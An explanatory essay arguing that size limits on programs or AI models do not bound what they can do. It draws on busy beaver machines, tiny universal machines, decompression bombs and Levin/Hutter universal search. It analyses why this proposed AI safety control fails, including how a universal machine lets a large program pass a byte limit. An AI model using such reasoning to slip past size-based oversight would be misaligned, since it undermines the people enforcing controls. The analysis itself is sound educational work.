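# Why limiting the size of a program or model does not limit what it can do

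## What is the size of a program or model, and why would anyone limit it for safety?

The size of a program or AI model is the amount of space it takes up when written down, measured in bytes, lines of code, or adjustable numbers. A size limit sets a maximum for that amount. As a safety measure, it rests on the common intuition that a small program or model can do only small things.

For many things, the intuition that limiting size limits effect is correct. Someone who buys only what is on a four-item shopping list comes home with four items. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules, and packing it differently can't increase that, because the energy is stored in the explosive itself. Limiting the weight of the bomb therefore limits the blast, though not how far any fires it starts can spread.

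A program's size may limit its effects less than a bomb's size does. A program can contain an instruction to repeat, and "do this a billion times" is hardly longer than "do this twice". The computer supplies the energy, memory and network connection, so the same program can do more when it runs on more computers. In January 2003, a self-copying program of 376 bytes, about the length of a short paragraph of English, spread around the internet within minutes.

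### Programs and what they run on

A bit is a choice between two symbols, usually written 0 and 1. Eight bits make a byte, enough to store one letter of English text. A program is a finite list of instructions for a computer, which stores them as bits, so every program has a definite length in bits. Its input is the data it receives from outside, such as a photograph or a typed question. Its running time is the number of steps it takes, or the time those steps take on a given machine, and its memory is the space it uses for intermediate results. A program's length does not include its running time or memory.

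The standard mathematical model of computation is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless paper tape divided into squares and a device that sits over one square at a time. The device has a dial with a fixed number of positions, called states. At every step, the device looks up the current dial position and the symbol under it in a table, which gives the symbol to write there, the direction to move and the new dial position. The table is the program. Most computer scientists accept that for anything a computer can compute, some such table will compute it.

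The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states and four rules that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. Each rule specifies a symbol, a direction and a next state, with two options for each, so the whole program fits in twelve bits. Two of the four rules are never used. The program stays the same length however long it runs, but after a trillion steps it has covered a trillion squares of tape.

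Turing's definition assumes an infinite tape and unlimited time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. These assumptions prevent a function from counting as uncomputable merely because the paper or the time ran out. As a result, some functions that are computable in theory may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe. The basic theory of computing therefore already separates a program's length, which is finite and fixed, from its *running resources*, meaning the time, memory, energy, network access and permissions that it uses while it runs.

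### Code length, description length and parameter count

A rule about "size" could refer to any of three quantities, and they can differ by factors of millions.

*Code length* is the simplest measure of size: the number of bytes or lines in the program as written. *Does Program Size Matter?* (Lipton and Regan, 2014) describes program size as the number of instructions it takes to compute something. It begins with DNA self-assembly, where researchers build shapes out of small DNA tiles and try to keep down the number of *types* of tile. The number of tiles hardly matters, because copying a tile is easy and making a new type is hard. Similarly, each instruction adds to code length only once, however often the computer carries it out.

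*Description length*, also called Kolmogorov complexity or algorithmic complexity, is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a thing or behaves as it does. J. P. Lewis uses this definition for digital objects. A file of a million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 occupies 125,000 bytes, but its description length is tiny because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses occupies the same number of bytes and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Moving to another language adds at most a fixed amount to the description length, the length of a translator between the two languages. No general method finds the shortest program. Anyone can show that a description length is at most some number by giving a program of that length, but usually nobody can show that no shorter program exists.

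*Parameter count* measures the size of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. A neural network is made of layers. A typical layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the outcome to the next layer. The stored numbers are the parameters. They start out random, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets them by repeatedly nudging each one in whichever direction improves the network's output on examples.

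*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows the whole process in 200 lines of code. The script trains a small language model, a network that predicts the next piece of a text, with 4,192 parameters on about 32,000 first names. After 1,000 training steps, which take about a minute on a laptop, the model produces plausible names such as "kamon" and "karai", not all of which are in the list. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, had 1.6 billion parameters, and Karpathy says modern models have hundreds of billions. Those models involve much more engineering than his script, but he says none of it changes the core algorithm.

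His script also shows that code length and parameter count have little to do with each other. Two settings near the top fix the network's width at 16 and its number of layers at 1. Changing them to 12,288 and 96 adds four characters to the file and raises the parameter count from 4,192 to about 174 billion. (The enlarged version would be hopelessly slow in this form, since the script handles one number at a time.) Description length can also be very different from parameter count. Before training, the script fills the network with random numbers from a generator, and if the generator starts from a known value, the script alone reproduces all of them. The 174 billion untrained parameters then have a description no longer than the script. After training, the parameters also depend on the training data, so a full description has to include either the data or the parameters themselves.

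The same gap appears in models that people use. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes its language model DeepSeek-V3 for anyone to download. The file that defines the network's structure is 421 lines long and takes up 17.6 kilobytes. The model's 671 billion parameters fill 163 files and, at one byte each, take up nearly 40 million times as much space as the structure file. DeepSeek also supplies settings files for versions of different sizes. These files are 417 bytes for 16 billion parameters, 455 bytes for 236 billion and 503 bytes for 671 billion, so the settings grow by only 86 bytes while the number of parameters grows about forty-fold. The company also licenses the code and the trained parameters under separate terms.

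The file that defines DeepSeek-V3 would therefore fit easily within a 100-kilobyte limit on code, but the complete model is millions of times larger than that. A size limit means little unless it specifies whether it applies to the code or to the complete model.

### One program, run for a second and for a year

Suppose a 500-byte program tries to open a locked file by testing every possible key, at 1.1 billion keys a second. In one second it can test every 30-bit key. In a year the same 500-byte program can test every 54-bit key, of which there are nearly 17 million times as many.

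The program's *capability* grew, meaning the range and difficulty of the tasks it can perform with a stated amount of time and memory, and stated inputs and access. The definition includes these conditions because "this program can break 54-bit keys" is neither true nor false until someone says how long the program may run and on what machine. The same program would need about 10²² years to break a 128-bit key, so a limit on its running time would prevent it from doing so, but a limit on its length would not.

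Its *effects* are what happens in the world because it ran. If the file is the owner's own photo archive with a forgotten password, the effect is a recovered archive. If the file belongs to a hospital and a thief runs the program, the effect is a crime. On a computer with no locked file, it opens nothing. The program's size, speed and capability are the same in all three cases, but its effects differ because they also depend on who ran it and what it could reach.

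### Why size appeals as a limit

People concerned about safety reasonably look at size first, because anyone can measure it before running the system. A file listing shows the number of bytes in a program, and a few seconds of arithmetic on a network's settings gives its parameter count. Testing capability requires running the system, which a cautious person would like to postpone, and it reveals only what the testers thought to try.

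Counting a program's bits always gives its size, but even some simple questions about its behaviour have no general method for answering them. Turing proved that no general procedure can take an arbitrary machine and decide whether it will ever print a given symbol (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem under the name PRINT?).

Counting also requires no understanding of what is inside, which matters a good deal for neural networks because their parameters are long lists of numbers that nobody can simply read. *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (Drexler, 2015), which proposes shrinking advanced AI systems to the least information that still lets them learn, makes this point about what the process removes: "Needlessly complex structures need not be understood to be discarded." Similarly, an inspector enforcing a bridge's weight limit can weigh a lorry without opening it.

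Lipton and Regan say that in practice a program's size probably matters much more than its running time or memory use, because longer code costs more to write and maintain, contains more bugs and creates more security problems. They find it odd that complexity theory, which studies the resources computation needs, is almost entirely about time and memory. Their observation supports keeping code short so that it has fewer mistakes and people can check it, but it does not show that a short program can do less when it works as its author intended.

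Finally, a size looks hard to dispute. Two inspectors who disagree about whether a model is dangerous will still count the same number of bytes. This holds for code length, once they agree on which files to count. It does not hold for description length, since nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program. For parameter count it holds less well than one might expect, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the word or fragment of a word that the model handles at one step. OpenAI reports in *gpt-oss* that its gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion "active" ones per token. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. For DeepSeek's later V4-Pro, The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 1.6 trillion in total and 49 billion active. A ceiling of 100 billion parameters would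 ban all three models on one reading and permit all three on the other. Still, a rule can settle that by stating which count it uses, and few other properties of an AI system come so close to being a plain matter of fact. (Where existing AI laws draw numerical lines, they mostly count the computation that went into training.)

A weight limit protects a bridge because too much weight can break it. How easily we can measure a program's size has no bearing on whether size is similarly related to the harm the program can do.

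To examine that relation it helps to put every kind of size into one unit. Code length in bytes becomes bits on multiplying by eight. A parameter count becomes bits on multiplying by the number of bits that store each parameter, often 16, 8 or 4, and adding the code. At eight bits per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 comes to about 5.4 trillion bits, and the key-testing program comes to 4,000. The question is then: *given only that an artifact has at most n bits, what follows about what it can do?*

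The word "only" rules out knowing how long the artifact will run, on what machine, with what input or with whose permissions. Because the limit is meant for safety, an answer has to hold for every artifact within it, including the most capable one. A limit of 500 bytes, or 4,000 bits, allows all 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ strings of that length, a number with more than 1,200 digits.

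## How much can a program of a given length do?

Only finitely many programs fit under a given length. Some never stop, but among those that do, one runs the longest, so a length limit sets a maximum running time for programs that stop. For two-symbol Turing machines that can be written in six bytes, the maximum is about 47 million steps, which a laptop can run in about a second. At eight bytes, the maximum is so high that no computer could reach it in the lifetime of the universe.

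### The busy beaver function

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó proposed a game in which players look for the Turing machine with a given number of states that runs longest before it stops. The machines use two symbols, 0 and 1, and start on a tape filled with 0s, so they have no input. A machine stops, or *halts*, when one of its rules sends it to a special halt state. The *busy beaver function*, S(n), gives the number of steps the winning machine with n states takes. Machines that never halt are excluded because any of them, such as the twelve-bit machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, would run longer than every machine that halts.

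With one state, the winner takes a single step. If a one-state machine doesn't halt at once, it moves to another square with a 0 on it, applies the same rule again and goes on like that forever. With two states, A and B, there are 20,736 possible tables, and none that halts takes more than six steps. This one takes exactly six:

| State | If the square holds 0 | If the square holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
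| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, go to B |
| B | write 1, move left, go to A | write 1, move right, halt |

The machine only ever writes on four squares of the tape. Numbered from left to right, it starts on square 3, in state A:

| Step | Square | State | Reads | Writes | Then | Tape afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | A | 0 | 1 | right, to B | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 4 | B | 0 | 1 | left, to A | 0 0 1 1 |
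| 3 | 3 | A | 1 | 1 | left, to B | 0 0 1 1 |
| 4 | 2 | B | 0 | 1 | left, to A | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | 1 | A | 0 | 1 | right, to B | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | 2 | B | 1 | 1 | right, halt | 1 1 1 1 |

The machine uses its earlier marks as a record of where it has been, which lets it take six steps with four rules. Larger machines can take far more steps per rule. S(3) is 21, S(4) is 107 and S(5) is 47,176,870.

In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no other five-state machine runs longer before halting took another 35 years. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it, though most of its members had no academic post. There are nearly 17 trillion five-state tables, but many differ only in rules that the machine never reaches or in the names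 of the states. The collaboration filled in each rule only when a machine first reached it, which cut the list to 181,385,789 machines.

For each of these, they had to show either that it halts, which they could do by running it, or that it never does. To show that a machine never halts, they wrote *deciders*, programs that mostly work by looking for a set of situations that includes the machine's starting point, contains no halt, and has no way out. A machine inside such a set runs forever. The deciders all failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. The collaboration wrote the whole argument in Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a proof, so readers don't have to trust that they didn't skip a machine.

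### What fits in 58 bits

A six-state machine has twelve rules, one for each combination of a state and a symbol. Each rule chooses one of two symbols to write, one of two directions and one of seven destinations (six states or halt), which gives 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 options. There are therefore 28¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹⁷, possible tables of rules. Since 2⁵⁸ is a little larger than this, 58 bits are enough to specify any table.

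Researchers write these tables in a shorthand where 1RB means "write 1, move right, go to state B" and Z means halt. The longest-running six-state machine that anyone has found is:

`1RB1RA_1RC1RZ_1LD0RF_1RA0LE_0LD1RC_1RA0RE`

The running time of the machine above is too large for ordinary notation, but it can be expressed in Donald Knuth's arrow notation. A single arrow is a power, so 10↑3 is 10³. A double arrow is a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power 10¹⁰, which is a 1 followed by ten billion zeros. 10↑↑4 already has more digits than the universe has atoms. The machine, which a contributor known only as mxdys discovered in June 2025, runs for more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The rightmost part of that number, 10↑↑8, is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, and the second tower's value is the height of a third.

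For comparison, the Planck time, the shortest interval physicists have much use for, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds. A computer that had taken one step per Planck time since the Big Bang would have taken about 10⁶¹ steps, a number that can be written out in full on one line.

The history of the six-state record also shows why the examples known so far are a poor basis for judging a size limit. Every record machine has been 58 bits long. In 1964 the best known one ran for 436 steps, so someone setting a six-state limit then would have expected a few hundred steps. The record was nearly 9 quadrillion by 1990, a number with more than 36,000 digits in 2010, and a tower of 15 tens in 2022. In June 2025 mxdys raised it to a tower of 11 million tens and then, nine days later, to its present value.

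Turing machines are not even an especially compact way to write programs. Tromp (2026), in *The largest number representable in 64 bits*, uses the lambda calculus, a language from around 1928 in which everything is a function. It has no built-in arithmetic or numbers. The number 2, for instance, is the function that takes an operation and performs it twice. One complete program in this language is 49 bits long:

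`0100011010000110011000000101101100000011100111010`

The 49-bit program's output is larger than Graham's number, which Martin Gardner described in 1977 as the largest number ever used in a serious mathematical proof. Graham's number is built in 64 rounds. The first round puts four arrows between two 3s, and each later round uses the previous result as the number of arrows. The program contains an operation, H, which turns a function into a faster-growing one by repeating it, much as repeated multiplication gives powers and repeated powers give towers. Tromp proves that applying H n times gives a function that grows faster than the one written with n arrows. The rest of the program feeds its own results back in as the number of times to apply H. In effect, it carries out more rounds than there are atoms in the universe, compared with 64 for Graham's number.

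Giving H one more argument produces a 61-bit program whose output is far larger still. The smallest known Turing machine that runs for more than Graham's number of steps has 14 states, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Graham's number*, and takes 168 bits in Tromp's encoding. The choice of language makes a large difference to programs this short, but a couple of dozen bytes are enough to exceed Graham's number in either language.

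### Why no formula gives the ceiling

No formula that a computer can evaluate converts a limit on a program's length into a limit on its running time, even a very generous limit.

Suppose there were one. Call it f(n), and suppose that every n-bit program that halts does so within f(n) steps. Then anyone could find out whether a given program halts:

1. Count the program's bits to get n, and calculate f(n).
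2. Run the program for f(n) steps.
3. If it has stopped, it halts. If it hasn't, it never will, because every n-bit program that halts would have done so by now.

But Turing showed that no procedure can do this for all programs. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when given its own text as input. The contrary program then loops forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. Given its own text, it would halt if and only if it didn't halt, which is a contradiction. (Any program and its input can be combined into one longer program that takes no input, so the result also covers programs without input.) The procedure therefore can't exist, and neither can f.

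A second proof shows the contradiction more directly. Suppose the code for calculating f takes 10,000 bits. A program can use that code to calculate f(1,000,000) and then count up to the result, one step at a time. The number 1,000,000 takes only 20 bits to write and the counting loop not many more, so the program is far shorter than a million bits and can be padded with unused text to exactly that length. It halts after more than f(1,000,000) steps, but f(1,000,000) was supposed to be the most steps a million-bit program could take before halting. Any formula for the limit can be used in this way to build a program that exceeds it.

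This holds for every formula that a computer can evaluate, including towers of powers and Graham's construction. S(n) eventually overtakes all of them.

### Short programs that nobody can predict

A six-state machine can be written as a 58-bit program, short enough to read at a glance, and researchers can now say whether most of these machines will halt or run forever. On 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of the six-state machines still undecided was down to 608, or 1,303 without grouping machines known to have the same outcome. The dated lists on BusyBeaverWiki show 1,618 a year earlier and more than a million in May 2023. *TMBR* (2026), BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin, attributes the faster progress in September 2026 largely to the growing use of AI solvers.

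The undecided machines are a minute share of all six-state tables, but a safety limit has to hold for every program it permits, and some of the undecided machines are very hard to settle. One of them, Antihydra, depends on a sequence that starts with 8 and is repeatedly multiplied by one and a half, rounding down, to give 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. The machine halts if, at any point, the odd numbers so far outnumber the even ones by more than two to one. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains that the question is closely related to the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about what happens when a number is repeatedly halved if it is even, or tripled and increased by 1 if it is odd.

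With a few more states, programmers can deliberately encode hard questions. Goldbach's conjecture, from 1742, holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that checks the even numbers in order and halts if it finds an exception. It takes 42 bytes, counted the same way as the six-state machines. Determining whether it ever halts would settle the conjecture.

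No amount of effort can determine S(748) from ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. One 748-state machine goes through all possible ZF proofs and halts if it finds a contradiction. If ZF could prove the value of S(748), it could also prove that this machine never halts, by working through that many steps. ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which Kurt Gödel showed that no such system can do unless it is inconsistent. The machine takes about 2.2 kilobytes to write down, so ZF can't establish the longest possible running time for a size limit of that length or more. Smaller machines may have the same property. BusyBeaverWiki reports that in September 2026 a Twitter user claimed to have found a 387-state one with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for a slightly stronger set of axioms, and then to have reduced it to 256 states, or about 640 bytes.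 A computer-checkable version of that result was still in progress at the end of the month.

### Short programs that can run any other program

All the machines so far started on a blank tape. Real programs receive input, which matters more for a size limit than how long a program can run on its own.

A *universal machine* is a fixed machine that can run any other machine's program when given that program as input. In the simplest design, its tape holds a list of the other machine's rules, a copy of that machine's tape, and a note of its current state and position. The universal machine looks up the current state and symbol, finds the matching rule, makes the change on the copied tape, updates the note and repeats, all without changing its own rules. Phones and laptops work on the same principle, which is why a new app doesn't require a new phone.

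In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) surveys the answers, including machines with 15 states and 2 symbols, 6 states and 4 symbols, and 4 states and 6 symbols. The machine with 6 states and 4 symbols has a table of 24 entries with 56 options each, so it fits in 140 bits, or less than 18 bytes.

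Many machines this small work by imitating a *tag system*, which repeatedly reads the first symbol of a string, adds a fixed string for that symbol to the end, and deletes the first two symbols. Marvin Minsky and John Cocke showed in the 1960s that such systems can carry out any computation, given suitable rules and a suitable starting string. Neary and Woods report that tiny universal machines do not have to take exponentially longer than the machines they imitate, although for decades the slow translation into tag systems made it look as if they did. For their own smallest machines, the number of steps grows roughly as the sixth power of the original machine's, and for slightly larger machines it grows as the square.

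A sixth power is still far too slow for practical use, but a much better machine fits in a few hundred bytes. The IOCCC, a contest for deliberately obscure C programs, published a universal machine for the lambda calculus that takes 650 bytes of C. The same machine takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes, when written in the lambda calculus itself. Justine (2022) got a working version for ordinary computers down to 521 bytes. These programs all follow a convention described in Rosetta Code's *Universal Lambda Machine*, in which the machine reads a program from the beginning of its input, applies it to the rest and outputs the result.

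Suppose a rule limits programs to one kilobyte. A developer with a ten-megabyte program can comply by submitting a 521-byte universal machine and supplying the larger program, translated into the machine's language, as input. With enough time and memory, the 521-byte program will do everything the ten-megabyte program does. Any limit above the length of a universal machine therefore rules out no computation. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar structure, since the software that runs it loads its parameters as data.

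If the rule counted the input as part of the program, it would have to count everything the program reads while it runs, including data that arrives over a network long after the inspection. Nobody can do that in advance on a machine with an internet connection.

What a machine with two states and four symbols can do depends heavily on its input. Blanchard and colleagues proved, along with their five-state result, that no machine of this size that halts from a blank tape takes more than 3,932,964 steps. Yet Neary and Woods list one machine of the same size that is universal, provided that its tape starts with a suitable repeating pattern on either side of the input instead of blanks. That machine never uses a halt state, so each of its eight rules has 16 options and the whole table fits in 32 bits, which is enough for any computation if the tape is suitably prepared.

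### Small files that expand

Compressed files use the same principle. A compressed file is in effect a short program for producing the original, and the unpacking software serves as the universal machine that runs it. For example, a million zeros in a row can be replaced by an instruction to repeat a zero a million times. Justine says that compression formats need "a small busy beaver that can produce large amounts of data", and suggests the lambda calculus for this.

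A *decompression bomb* is a compressed file designed to expand as much as possible. The best-known example, 42.zip, is about 42 kilobytes long. It contains 16 compressed files, each of which contains 16 more, and so on through five layers, making 16⁵, or 1,048,576, files at the bottom. Each of these expands to 4.3 gigabytes, so unpacking everything would produce about 4.5 petabytes, some 100 billion times the size of the original file. Writing that much data at a gigabyte per second would take 52 days and fill 225 hard disks of 20 terabytes each.

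Most computers run out of disk space long before that, so a mail server or virus scanner that automatically unpacks the files it receives can fill its disk or memory and stop working. Limiting the size of attachments doesn't prevent this, because the bomb is small enough to pass almost any such limit. Scanners instead limit how many layers they open, how much they write and how long they spend on one file.

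Smaller expansions don't require tricks. Tromp notes that typing the eight characters 9^999999 into bc, a Linux calculator program, produces a number with 954,242 digits.

### What stops a short program

A large value of S(n) does not mean that n-state machines can cause great harm. A busy beaver merely runs for a long time, and physical limits would stop it long before it reached 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps. A laptop running the six-state champion would only get warm and gradually fill its memory with 0s and 1s until someone switched it off. Tromp's 49-bit program is no more dangerous than that.

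But in this case the laptop's memory, its power supply or the person at the switch stops the machine, not the program's length. At a billion steps per second, an hour allows 3.6 trillion steps, whether the program takes up eight bytes or eight gigabytes. To noticeably restrict running time, a length limit would have to be no more than a few bytes, and no one could write much useful software that short. Under any limit a regulator might plausibly set, the shortest programs can already use all the time and memory they are given.

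A program can run for a very long time without producing anything useful. When the six-state champion halts, it has written an enormous number of 1s that nobody needs. The 500-byte key-testing program also runs for a long time, and nearly all of the keys it tests fail, but it ends by finding the one that opens the file.

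## Can a short program solve hard problems?

A short program can solve hard problems without containing any method for solving them, if it can recognise a correct answer. It can try every possible method until one works. In 1973 Leonid Levin published a way to do this that is only a constant factor slower than the best possible method. The factor is usually enormous, but a little stored knowledge makes it much smaller. A chess program of less than four kilobytes can play better than a grandmaster.

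The key-testing program can find a key its programmer never knew because it can immediately check whether each key opens the locked file. Many other problems also have solutions that are far easier to check than to find. For example, a computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and confirm that they give a certain 600-digit number, but finding the primes from that number is very hard. Computer scientists call these *inversion problems*. The task in each is to find an input for which a quick calculation produces a given result.

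### Universal search

The key-testing program tries answers one at a time. For many problems, a cleverer program would find the answer in far fewer steps, but no one knows how to write it. Levin's *universal search* therefore tries programs instead of answers.

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the subject, builds the method up from two programs. Suppose that A and B can both solve a problem, but nobody knows which is faster. A computer can run both at half speed and stop when either one produces the answer, which takes twice as long as running the faster program alone. Universal search does the same with every program there is:

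1. Run all programs side by side, and give each program p a share 2^−l(p) of the total time, where l(p) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 of the time, and an 11-bit program gets half as much.
2. Whenever a program produces an output, check whether it solves the problem. If it doesn't, discard it and carry on.
3. Stop at the first output that passes.

The shares must not add up to more than the time available. They never do if no program in the language is the beginning of another. For instance, the programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on would get shares of a half, a quarter, an eighth, a sixteenth and so on, which never add up to more than the whole.

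Turing showed that no procedure can identify in advance every program that will run forever. Such programs cause no trouble here, because each one uses only its own share of the time.

The limit on the search time follows in a few lines. Suppose that some program p solves the problem in t steps, including the steps needed to check its answer. It receives a fraction 2^−l(p) of the time, so it has had its t steps once the whole search has taken 2^l(p) × t steps. By then the search has stopped, either because p succeeded or because another program got there first. Therefore:

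**search time ≤ 2^l(p) × t**

This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the best one, even if nobody has written it down. The factor 2^l(p) depends on the solver's length, not on the particular case. If one solver can draw up timetables for schools of any size, universal search is slower by the same factor for a village school as for a large university. So if a fast timetabling method exists, universal search is also fast in the sense that theorists use.

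An ordinary computer can't run infinitely many programs at once, so practical descriptions divide the search into phases. In the version in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), phase i runs every program of up to i bits. A program of length L gets at most 2^(i−L) steps, including checking. In phase 30, a 10-bit program gets about a million steps, a 20-bit program gets 1,024 and a 30-bit program gets one. The next phase restarts every program with twice the step limit.

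Starting again in each phase at most doubles the total running time. Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives a short proof by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the theory of description length. The phases take at most 2, 4, 8 and so on up to T steps, which add up to less than 2T, so all the earlier phases together take less time than the last one. If a solver narrowly runs out of time in one phase, it can't finish until the next, which can double the total again.

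The search program is short. It needs a universal machine to run the candidates, a loop that allocates steps among them, and a checker. Justine's universal machine takes 521 bytes, and the loop adds little. A programmer who knows how to recognise an answer can write the program without knowing how to find one.

### A second or 36,000 years

Suppose that a computer carries out a billion steps per second, and that the best solver for some problem needs 1,000 steps, including checking. The solver on its own would finish in a millionth of a second. Universal search has to find it first, and the limit on how long this takes depends heavily on the solver's length:

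| Length of the solver | Longest search time |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Each extra bit in the solver's length doubles the time needed to find it by searching through possible programs. Useful programs are rarely as short as 60 bits, which is less than eight bytes. For a 500-byte solver, the search time grows by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰.

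The search may stop well before it reaches a clever solver, because a program that prints the right answer also passes the check. For a 54-bit key, the program "print this key" takes 54 bits plus the length of the print instruction. If that instruction takes ten bits, universal search needs at most about a thousand times as long as trying the keys directly. A successful search may therefore find only the key to one file rather than a reusable method.

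### Searching for proofs instead

Universal search spends nearly all its time on programs that produce rubbish. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes an algorithm that runs a program for any length of time only after finding a proof that the program is correct. It starts from a slow program that is known to be right, or from an exact specification of the problem, and divides the computer's time between three processes:

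- The first gets 10 per cent of the time and goes through all possible proofs in a formal system of logic. It looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same results as the original, and that p never takes more than a certain number of steps. That number, t_p(x), may depend on the input x. When the process finds such a proof, it adds p and its time limit to a list.
- The second also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the time limits on the list for the input in question, again giving shorter entries more time, and keeps track of which program has the lowest limit.
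- The third gets 80 per cent. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit for 1 step, then starts again with 2 steps, 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program whenever the second process has found one. When a program finishes, the whole algorithm prints the result and stops.

Hutter proves that, for every program p with a proof of this kind, the total time is at most

**5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p**

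where d_p and c_p are constants that don't depend on the input. The 5 comes from the third process. Once it has a program that needs t steps, it may have to wait until its doubling allowance exceeds t. The allowance is then at most 2t, and all the allowances so far add up to at most 4t. With only 80 per cent of the computer's time, 4t steps take as long as 5t steps would at full speed.

One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two square tables of numbers with n rows each. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster known method takes a number proportional to n^2.81. Levin's search doesn't help here, because Hutter knew of no guaranteed way to check an answer that was quicker than the faster method itself. But if some undiscovered program needs only about n² log n steps, and a proof of this exists, Hutter's algorithm would come within a factor of 5 of that program on large enough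 tables, given the standard method as a starting point.

The inputs would have to be so large that this result is useless in practice. The constant c_p covers the time spent searching for the proof, and it is roughly 40 × 2^(l+1) × l², where l is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of only 1,000 bytes, that is more than 10²⁴¹⁰ steps, far more than any computer could run in the lifetime of the universe. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous".

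The theorem is still a problem for size limits. Putting the shortest program that provably computes some function inside Hutter's algorithm, however slow that program is, adds only a fixed amount to its length. On hard enough inputs, the result is at most about five times slower than any other program with a proof and an easily calculated time limit. Hutter concludes that longer programs can save only a finite number of steps, though that number may be 10²⁴¹⁰. A longer program can save those steps because it can have the fast method written into it and skip the search for a proof.

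Each algorithm works only for certain problems. Levin's needs a quick way to check answers, such as trying a password to see whether it opens the account. Hutter's needs a formal specification, a proof of correctness and a provable time limit that is quick to calculate. For some programs, such as those that find the shortest route through a list of cities, the time limit may be as hard to calculate as the answer, and the running time is then again multiplied by a huge factor. Hutter says his theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Writing a good novel, for example, has neither a formal specification nor a quick check, so neither algorithm works for it.

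### Exchanging knowledge for time

Solomonoff saw in the 1980s how to reduce the factor 2^l(p). According to Chedid, Solomonoff argued that a machine should not start from scratch on every problem, any more than people do, but should keep its earlier solutions and build new programs out of references to them.

Suppose a machine has a library of 1,024 routines. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them. If running two of these routines in turn solves a new problem, the new solver takes about 20 bits to write down, even if each routine would take thousands of bits to write out in full. Universal search can then find the combination in about a second, if running and checking it takes 1,000 steps.

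Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, express this idea as an exact tradeoff. They consider tasks whose answers can be checked, such as writing code that passes a set of tests or writing a proof that a program can verify. They point out that a program can eventually solve these tasks without learning anything, for example by trying every possible proof. The benefit of learning is that it saves time.

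Achille and Soatto measure the benefit of past data by comparing a solution's description length on its own with its *conditional description length*, the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when the program can also use available information, here the past data. If the data shorten the description by d bits, the greatest possible speed-up is a factor of 2^d. They prove this both for ordinary programs and for language models that write out their reasoning.

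In the earlier example, a search for a 60-bit solver could take 36,500 years. If stored experience saves 40 bits (five bytes), only 20 bits remain, and the search takes about a second.

Capability can therefore come from running time or from stored knowledge, and a size limit restricts only the knowledge. That might still be a useful restriction, because replacing knowledge with time takes a huge amount of computation. A million computers running for a year can carry out about 32 trillion times as many steps as one such computer running for a second. In a blind search, those extra steps make up for only 45 missing bits of knowledge, which is less than six bytes.

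A small amount of knowledge can greatly speed up a search, because each relevant bit can cut the search time by up to half. A program of n bits can hold at most n bits of relevant knowledge, so its size caps the speed-up from stored knowledge at a factor of 2^n. Under a 500-byte limit, that cap is 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, far more than any practical search would need. The limit matters only for tasks that require more than 4,000 bits of relevant information.

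How much stored data speeds up a search depends more on which bits are stored than on how many. A terabyte of weather records doesn't shorten the search for a key, but a note that the owner always uses a birthday shortens it enormously. Achille and Soatto also prove that the complexity of the process that produced the data limits the speed-up. If a 10-bit program generated all of a machine's past experience and its new tasks, the experience can speed up the search by a factor of about a thousand at most, however much of it there is.

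They warn that a large model with unlimited computation could therefore solve every task that has a checker by brute force and learn nothing. They compare such a model to a savant, and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation instead of accuracy alone. Without a time limit, a system that tries every possible answer can score as well on a test as one with good methods.

### Narrower searches with a guide

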